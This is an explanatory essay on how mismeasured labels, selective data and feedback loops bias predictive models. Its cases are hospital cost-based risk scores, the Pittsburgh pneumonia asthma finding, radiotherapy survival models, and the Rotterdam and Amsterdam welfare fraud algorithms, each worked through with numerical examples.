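The data don't include group membership, but last year's spending reflects each person's access to care. If nobody's illness or access changes, next year's spending will be the same, and a model that learns this will predict it exactly, with an average squared error of zero in both groups. But a person with a score of 16 has four conditions if they are in group A and eight if they are in group B.

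Suppose the programme has 20 places. The 20 highest scores all belong to group A, so 15 people in group A with six conditions get places, while the five people in group B with eight conditions do not. If the programme ranked people by number of conditions instead, the ten people with eight would come first. The other ten places would go to some of the 30 people with six conditions, and each group would get about half the places.

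More data or a better model would not help, since this one already predicts spending without error, but a less accurate model might. If the developers removed last year's spending and left only the number of conditions, the model would predict the average of the two groups, $3,000 per condition. Its predictions would be 25% too low for group A and 50% too high for group B, but it would rank people exactly by illness, which is closer to the hospital's goal. Unlike the errors in a restaurant's rating, which are largely luck and can favour any restaurant, the error in spending always counts against people with poor access to care.

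Obermeyer and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower spending on Black patients. Poorer people find it harder to use health care, even when they have insurance, because of transport, work or child care. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with late treatment.

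### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total spending, another avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

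| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. This makes little difference to a hospital trying to prevent expensive emergencies, because the two models were almost equally good at finding avoidable spending.

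Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

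After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the system's inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

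This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, since nothing else had changed. It is weaker evidence that patients would be better off, because the 84% figure describes scores rather than patients' health, and the manufacturer had not yet built the new label into a released product when the study appeared.

The measurement may also be partly circular. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision systems before hospitals use them, sets three conditions for a measure of need in an audit. The measure must not depend on the training label, a clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of care, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. The original finding meets the first condition, because the system predicted spending and the researchers measured illness. But if the health part of the new label was a count of chronic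 conditions, as in the researchers' own experiments, testing the repair with that count was likely to show an improvement. Blood tests would have been a stricter test.

### Records of illness are also records of care

A count of chronic conditions is closer to need than spending is, but poor access can distort it too. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the real gap at the hospital was larger than 26.3%. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health care organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that patients have to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose them, and they therefore recommend comparing several measures of health. Even that may not be enough. Blood pressure readings, for example, also exist only for people who come in for care. In their review of measurement in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making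 Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note that a second measure can have the same weakness as the first.

Two of the 2019 study's researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had already argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure both the inputs and the outcomes of a prediction imperfectly, and that a model can reproduce and even magnify the errors. Their example was a model that predicted strokes from patients' medical records. According to *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, its strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which is a medically plausible cause of stroke.

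These events all happen to people who go to the doctor. The label was a billing code for stroke, which a patient got only after seeking care, having the right tests and receiving the diagnosis. Someone who had a mild stroke and stayed at home counted as healthy. The model had therefore learned largely to identify people who use a lot of health care. A hospital that used it to choose whom to offer preventive treatment would have tended to miss people who rarely see a doctor.

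The *Playbook* describes similar mismatches that its writers found while working with hospitals, insurers and public agencies. Clinics want to predict who will choose to skip an appointment, but their data on missed appointments also include people who had no way of getting there. Systems that grade knee arthritis learn from radiologists' readings of X-rays, which miss some causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups.

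Staff in emergency departments often use an index to judge how urgent each case is and decide who is seen first. The index is based on a nurse's judgement, but also on how many resources the patient is likely to use. Researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses at one medical centre to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then checked the hospital's records. They found that the index caught these conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients.

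A medical device can also be biased because it measures the right quantity inaccurately. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, are less accurate for Black patients, probably because their developers relied mostly on data from White patients. Comparing the readings with blood samples exposes this error. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect. For example, comparing the spending model's predictions with actual spending reveals nothing wrong.

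### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how many health systems still choose patients by predicted cost. Public records are poor even for more visible tools, such as clinical algorithms that use a patient's race. The California Health Care Foundation reports that California has no consistent inventory of them.

The available evidence suggests that past use of care still plays a large part in selecting patients. In *Finding the Right Five Percent*, Bacaj (2026) writes that many selection methods still emphasise past use of health services, though she is an executive at a company that sells care management and so has an interest in describing existing methods as crude. Optum, a large health services company, advertises a product that selects patients by combining quality measures, patterns of use and indicators of risk. That is broader than a cost prediction, but the description doesn't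 state how much weight each part carries or what label the models learn from.

Researchers also continue to develop better cost predictions, which makes sense when the goal is to estimate how much money a health plan will need. The 2025 cost-prediction paper reports that existing models predict the costs of high-need patients poorly, and that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, underpays these patients' health plans as a result. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts cost projections as a basis for pricing and financial reserves, but warns that predicted spending alone may be the wrong way to find people who would benefit from extra care.

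Past spending can mislead even in payment decisions. If a group has received too little care, a formula fitted to its past spending will pay the health plans that cover the group too little to correct the shortfall. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, addresses this problem in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private plans run. The researchers set fairer spending targets and built two algorithms to meet them. The brief concludes that such changes can make payments fairer without reducing overall predictive performance.

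Chronic conditions remain the most thoroughly tested alternative to cost for choosing patients. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of bias based on how a model's performance changes as it learns from more data. They found a difference between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. This supports the 2019 result with a different method, though the finding is still about data, not patients' health.

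Even with a better measure of illness, a hospital would still have to work out which patients to choose for extra care, because the sickest are not always the ones a programme can help most. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) therefore takes the health of the whole population as the quantity to maximise. Its numerical illustrations use Medicare data on 1,626 patients who began care management in spring 2018 and 37,846 who did not receive it. The data describe each patient by 29 recorded conditions, such as heart failure and depression. Patients who start care management may differ from the others in ways the list leaves out, such as how willing they are to seek help, so a difference in their later health may not be an effect of the programme.

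## Pneumonia deaths: a prediction that ignored the treatment behind it

In the spending data, patients who received too little care looked healthier than they were. Good care can also distort records by making patients in great danger look safe. The best-known example comes from Pittsburgh, where researchers in the 1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. Patients with mild cases can recover at home on antibiotics, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. The researchers wanted to identify as many of these patients as possible without sending home anyone who needed hospital care.

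Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The records came from 78 hospitals and gave 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did. Seven of the eight could pick out the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom one or two died.

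The team chose its objective carefully. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) gave more weight to sending home a patient who then dies than to admitting one who would have recovered anyway, because the first error is much worse. The project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low risk to die. A model that met this standard put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. It classified only 45% of all patients correctly, compared with 90% for a model that weighted both errors equally, but it was better for this purpose.

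The researchers wanted to know which patients would be safe at home, but every patient in their records had been treated in hospital. They therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Both papers state this assumption, and both groups planned to check it with further data.

### How asthma came to look protective

Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that wrote its model as a list of if-then rules, such as one that put patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood in the low-risk group. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients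 straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

Caruana had been on the original team, but this account appeared two decades later, and the 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention the rule. Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients, and it also gave asthmatics a lower risk, so the pattern in the data is real. The explanation is less well documented, because they do not report how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how many died. Asthmatics may also have sought help sooner than other patients.

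To see why the pattern is dangerous, suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. It treats all the asthmatics in intensive care and everyone else on ordinary wards.

| Group | Patients | Death rate in the records | Death rate if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 900 | 10% | 10% |

The records contain 95 deaths, 5 among the asthmatics and 90 among the others. A model trained on them predicts a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else, and a test on held-back records confirms both figures. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 7%, the asthmatics go home, 20 of them die instead of 5, and total deaths rise to 110. The hospital should have kept the asthmatics and sent the other 900 patients home. Deaths would have stayed at 95, and there would have been 900 fewer admissions.

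Doctors would probably have prevented much of this harm. The team designed the model to advise physicians who were unsure where to treat a patient, and a physician who has always sent asthmatics to intensive care is unlikely to stop because of a score. The danger is greater if staff follow the score automatically or cannot see what produced it.

### Present practice and new decisions

The model in this example correctly estimates how likely an asthmatic is to die when doctors treat asthmatics as they do now. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs to know how likely an asthmatic is to die at home. The recorded risk for a group of similar patients mixes two risks:

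recorded risk = s × (risk with treatment) + (1 − s) × (risk without treatment),

where s is the share of the group that gets the treatment. The formula assumes that doctors do not pick out the healthier or sicker members of the group. With all asthmatics in intensive care, s is 1 and the recorded risk is 5%. If only half of them went there, it would be 12.5%. Below a share of two-thirds, asthma would start to look dangerous in the records, although nothing about the disease had changed. The asthma rule therefore depends on the habits of doctors as much as on the illness. This is a case of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal failure, since acting on the prediction changes s.

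To estimate the risk of treating a patient at home, researchers need similar patients who were treated differently. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, the records contain no asthmatics treated at home, and collecting more records of the same kind won't help. If doctors sent a few home, they presumably chose the mildest cases, whose survival is a poor guide to how the others would fare. Researchers can correct for recorded differences, such as age or blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that somebody looked very ill.

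Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would remove this problem, but Cooper and colleagues rejected such a trial as unethical because it would send home some severely ill people whom any doctor would have admitted. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model. If the doctors with access treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well, that would be evidence that the model helped. Such a trial can show whether using the model is safe overall without anyone having to estimate each patient's risk at home.

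The project also had a second set of data, on 2,287 patients from five institutions. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to predict deaths, severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care. These data at least include patients treated at home as well as in hospital, but doctors had decided who was treated where.

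The same difficulty arises outside medicine. Coston and colleagues describe child welfare workers who must judge how much danger a child faces if nobody takes further action. But records of past reports also reflect what social workers did in response. Anyone who knew the risk both with and without action could work out the treatment effect, which also matters in choosing which jobseekers to support.

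### Harm that leaves the accuracy intact

If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of the model, 20% of them would have died, not the 5% it predicted. Comparing the predictions with the results would have exposed the mistake, but only after people had died. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can also do harm without losing any of the kind of accuracy that hospitals check most often.

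In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest and trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

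The example has no figures, so suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The model predicts survival rates of 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, and the centre treats only patients whose predicted rate is above 50%.

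| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rises because the two tumour groups now differ more. The squared error also falls, even though the forecast for fast-growing tumours is now wrong, because the deaths of these patients have become easier to predict.

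The proof covers a deliberately simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment, which doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. The new policy treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is good, such as survival, and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of it, the AUC cannot fall after the change. The policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so a good test result beforehand does not rule out harm.

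Within this setting, a change in AUC can be either good or bad news.

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

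The last row covers the common case of a new preventive treatment for people at high risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill, so their outcomes look more like everyone else's and the model's AUC drops. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy had declined would be ending a successful policy.

A calibration check, which tests whether a model's predicted rates match the observed ones, would have caught the radiotherapy model's error. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. Researchers assess calibration much less often than AUC. But good calibration does not prove that a model is beneficial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment does not affect the outcome.

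Nobody knows how often such harm occurs. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found policies that harmed patients while AUC held steady or rose, without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. They note that doctors use survival scores in small cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook the burden of treatment, as in their example, but they don't show that those scores have harmed anyone. The paper covers cases where everyone or no one is treated, which is rare in real hospitals, and leaves more complicated cases to later work. In a preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) criticise American and European regulators' guidance for recommending monitoring that focuses on predictive performance. Like the Pittsburgh team, they favour randomising doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes.

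### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction may change the outcome it describes if somebody acts on it, which researchers call performative prediction. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that those pupils can get help. Suppose that 60 of 100 flagged pupils would drop out without help, compared with 20 of 100 others. If extra teaching cuts the number of flagged pupils who drop out to 20, they do as well as the rest, and the forecast looks worthless.

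Kim and Perdomo distinguish between forecasting an outcome accurately and steering people towards a good one. If y is 1 for a pupil who graduates and 0 for one who does not, and ŷ is the prediction, a forecaster tries to minimise (ŷ − y)², while a school that wants pupils to graduate tries to minimise 1 − y, which doesn't contain ŷ. A more accurate forecast can only help the school when predictions don't influence events, but when they do, the two aims can conflict, as in the radiotherapy example, where the error shrank as more patients died.

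Retraining can make such harm permanent. If the centre updates its model with the new results, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%. The model is then calibrated and its average squared error falls again, to 0.20, but the centre has even less reason to treat these patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would slow the feedback loop, but it helps only if some comparable patients still receive the treatment.

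*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the treatment later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be treating such patients with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases in which the patient would have died even with treatment. The death still appears to confirm the prediction, and nobody can tell whether treatment would have worked. Benefit inspections create another kind of feedback, because they determine which cases of fraud are recorded.

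Kim and Perdomo propose a model that takes the decision as an input and so gives a separate prediction for each option. They prove that if past decisions were assigned at random, ordinary training methods can produce a single model that, for many different aims, gives decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set. The result assumes that a decision affects the person's outcome but not who turns up or what their records contain. Schools could sometimes meet the requirement for random assignment by allocating scarce tutoring by lottery, but for pneumonia it would again mean sending severely ill people home at random.

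### What a readable model can reveal

The Pittsburgh team noticed the asthma rule because its program produced rules that people could read. The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact about a patient a weight. Their AUC was 0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset, and only about 0.02 higher on the other. But nobody could tell what a network had learned, and the team judged the networks too risky to use on patients. It chose logistic regression because, although that model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, the researchers could correct the weight by hand.

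Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule program had learned the pattern, the neural networks had certainly learned it too. That inference is reasonable, because the networks trained on the same kind of data and made better predictions, but the researchers could have tested it by giving a network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. They would first have had to suspect asthma, though, and they worried mainly about patterns that nobody suspected. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually intensive care and therefore look safe.

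Rejecting the networks may have meant missing a chance to improve care. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in prediction for such a common disease could improve care substantially. But some of a network's extra accuracy may come from learning which patients doctors treat intensively, and that accuracy doesn't help decide whom to send home.

There is also less need now to choose between accuracy and readability. The 2015 model adds up a separate score for each of the 46 facts and for ten pairs of them, and a doctor can inspect every score as a graph. Its AUC on the pneumonia data was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of random forests, whose models are hard to read. The graphs also showed that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain had lower predicted risks, perhaps because they too got earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s team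 had missed both patterns despite having readable models.

An expert who finds a suspicious pattern still has to work out the correct risk. In the invented hospital, a model trained without the asthma column would predict a 9.5% risk for everyone. Asthmatics would no longer look safest, but the prediction would be less than half their true risk at home. The expert could raise the figure by hand, but would have to find the right value outside the records.

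In a 2017 talk, Caruana insisted that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients. The pneumonia case supports this as a precaution, but doctors could catch that error by reading the model only because the rule contradicted what they already knew. The radiotherapy model's single rule is that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. Any cancer specialist could understand that rule and would agree with it, but the model would still lead the centre to stop treating the patients who benefit.

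## Benefit fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A benefits office finds out whether a claimant has broken the rules only if it investigates, and it investigates few claimants. It therefore doesn't know the outcome for most of its cases, whereas the pneumonia researchers knew whether each patient in their records had survived. Rotterdam and Amsterdam nevertheless trained models on the results of past investigations to decide whom to investigate next.

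Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people, who must report any change in their finances or living situation. Its investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, where they reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes. Claimants have lost some or all of their benefits because of small errors, or have ended up with large sums to repay.

From 2017 Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and its code, along with training data that the city had disclosed by accident. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how they tested the model,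 and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) gives WIRED's account.

### How Rotterdam ranked its claimants

The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills, the length of the last relationship and how often the person had emailed the city. Of these, 54 came from caseworkers' impressions. The software turned any comment by a caseworker into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so a remark that somebody was eager to find work counted the same as a remark that they were not. About half of the people in the data had a 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

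The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree assigned a person a number based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether they were a woman. The training program built the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by this score, regarded the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

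### What the label recorded

Officials said they wanted to find unreported changes quickly and correct people's payments before the consequences became worse. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The label recorded whether the investigation had found a breach of the rules, as it had in about half of the cases.

This label covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. Rotterdam says many breaches happen because claimants do not understand how to report small changes. Somebody who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to fill in a form wrongly, so a model may learn that poor Dutch predicts a breach. That prediction could be correct, and even useful if the city responded by helping the person with the form, but it is a bad reason to search their home.

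The data also had selective labels, because the city had randomly selected only some of the people it investigated. It chose others because of anonymous tips, or through checks on a whole category of people, such as all the men in one postcode. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of claimants, far below the rate in the training data.

WIRED gives a theoretical example in which the city mostly investigates men at random and women after tips. To put figures on it, suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have broken a rule. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 breaches. It also checks 500 women reported by their neighbours and finds 250, because half the tips are right. A model trained on these 1,000 cases will give women a risk of 50% and men 20%, and a test on held-back cases won't reveal the mistake.

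Rotterdam declined to explain how it had selected the people in the data, so nobody outside the city knows whether anything like this happened. But young people were clearly underrepresented in the training data, which included 52 people under 27 when a representative sample of its size would have included about 880. Age was still the model's most important input by a wide margin, and being young raised a person's score.

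### Who scored high

Braun and colleagues compared the model's scores for actual groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. They also scored the same people twice, changing one characteristic the second time. The Pittsburgh researchers could have run this second test on their neural networks. The table combines results from both tests and from profiles in which the journalists changed several characteristics at once.

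| Comparison | Method | Relative chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch, compared with good Dutch | Changed only the language answers | 2.2 times |
| Money problems, compared with none | Compared actual groups | More than 2 times |
| Parents, compared with people without children | Compared actual groups | About 2 times |
| Women, compared with men | Changed only gender | 1.25 times |
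| Mothers with money problems, compared with men with the opposite characteristics | Changed several characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers, compared with single Dutch men | Changed several characteristics | More than 5 times |

The two methods can give quite different results. When the journalists changed only whether somebody had a child, the score changed little, so most of the gap between parents' scores and other people's came from circumstances that tend to go with parenthood.

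These figures show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not that the scores were wrong. Young parents, for example, may break the reporting rules more often. To find out, the journalists would have needed the result of each investigation, which the city refused to release. They also point out that even a real difference in recorded breaches might reflect where investigators had looked in the past.

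Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If that held for ordinary claimants, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 breaches instead of 210. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right, since a hundred extra breaches would matter to a benefits office. But about 685 of the 1,000 people would still go through an investigation that found no breach.

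The city accepted that the model was biased and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The city had changed the model's inputs four times without solving the problem. According to the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors backed by the national government had also objected that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results.

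### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Even a fairly good model will mostly flag innocent people if fraud is rare enough. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 60% of the fraudulent claimants and 9% of everyone else. It would flag 120 fraudulent claimants and 882 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits fraud | 120 | 80 | 200 |
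| Does not commit fraud | 882 | 8,918 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,002 | 8,998 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,002 people flagged, 120 are guilty, or about 12%. The other 882 are false positives. They outnumber the guilty because 9% of a very large group is more than 60% of a very small one. Statisticians call the share of fraud in the whole population the base rate, and the calculation can be written as

share guilty = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w),

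where b is the base rate, c is the share of fraudsters the system catches and w is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags.

Catching more fraudsters would barely change this. If the system caught all 200, only 18% of the people it flagged would be guilty. Cutting the share of innocent people it wrongly flags from 9% to 1% would instead raise the figure to 55%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either. The system classifies about 90% of claimants correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

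On the other hand, an inspector who picked people at random would find fraud in 2% of cases, so inspections guided by the score find it six times as often. Whether that justifies using the score depends on what happens to the 882. A request for one missing payslip is a minor nuisance, while a home visit or a suspended payment can do serious harm.

These figures depend heavily on how the label is defined. Suppose the system flags any breach of the rules, including honest mistakes, and that 21% of the 10,000 claimants have committed one, as Rotterdam's random checks suggest. With the same error rates, it flags 1,971 people, of whom 1,260, or 64%, have broken a rule. But if only 200 of the claimants are deliberate fraudsters and the system catches 60% of them too, they make up just 6% of the people it flags. Most of the rule-breakers it flags have made honest mistakes, so the 64% doesn't measure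 its success at catching fraud.

### How inspections can confirm themselves

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the new training data included people the model had selected. This can create a feedback loop. In a hypothetical example with two districts, North and South, exactly 10% of claimants in each have broken a rule. By chance, past inspections have found 60 breaches in North and 40 in South. The office can make 1,000 inspections a year and uses the running total of breaches to decide where.

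| | Inspections (North / South) | Breaches found | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60 / 40 |
| In proportion to the total, year 1 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 120 / 80 |
| In proportion to the total, year 2 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 180 / 120 |
| All to the higher total, year 1 | 1,000 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 160 / 40 |
| All to the higher total, year 2 | 1,000 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 260 / 40 |

If the office divides its inspections in proportion to past findings, North keeps getting 60% of inspections and accounting for 60% of recorded breaches, so each year's results seem to confirm the policy. If the office sends every inspector to the district with the higher total of recorded breaches, South gets no more inspections and North's share of the total rises from 60% to 87% in two years.

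*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. It models the software as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Every day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The share of red balls is the system's current estimate of how much of the crime happens in the red area.

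When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at one half. The final share depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the final share will usually be between 50% and 70%. Recording more crimes does not correct the share to one half.

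The result is worse when crime rates differ. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the model eventually sends all the police to the second area. Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California, where estimates of drug use implied that one district should get 56.7% of the patrols and another the rest. In the simulation, the first district ended up with all of them. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

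Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before the system learns from them, and a larger share where there are more patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in another, and crime is equal, they will discover about 90 crimes in the first area for every 10 in the second. Dropping 90% of the records from the first and 10% from the second leaves nine from each. In the simulations, this correction led the system to the right share of patrols for each area. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if officers don't discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

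Runaway feedback was probably less likely in Rotterdam's system than in the urn. The urn counts only crimes, while the city's data also included investigations that found nothing. In the two-district example, a model with those records could calculate that inspectors found breaches in 10% of cases in both districts. The city also kept making random checks, which produced some evidence about people with low scores. But neither protection corrects for tips that make one group look worse than another, and neither helps much with a group that hardly appears in the data, such as the 52 young people. No published test shows how strong the feedback in Rotterdam was.

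### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished from MIT Technology Review, describes the project and follows a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city meant Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who read new benefit applications and decide which to pass to investigators. More than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

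Amsterdam's model avoided several of Rotterdam's problems. It used only 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background. Like the 2015 pneumonia model, it was a type of model that people can read. Its labels still came from about 3,400 old investigations and recorded whether each application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was partly a matter of opinion.

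Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, objected and persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the invented system in the table above would be correct for 17% of the people it flagged.

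### Choosing a definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested its model for bias. Officials wanted to spread needless investigations fairly across groups, so they compared the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Other definitions of bias led to conflicting conclusions about the first version of the model.

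| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both results were possible because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this comparison were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

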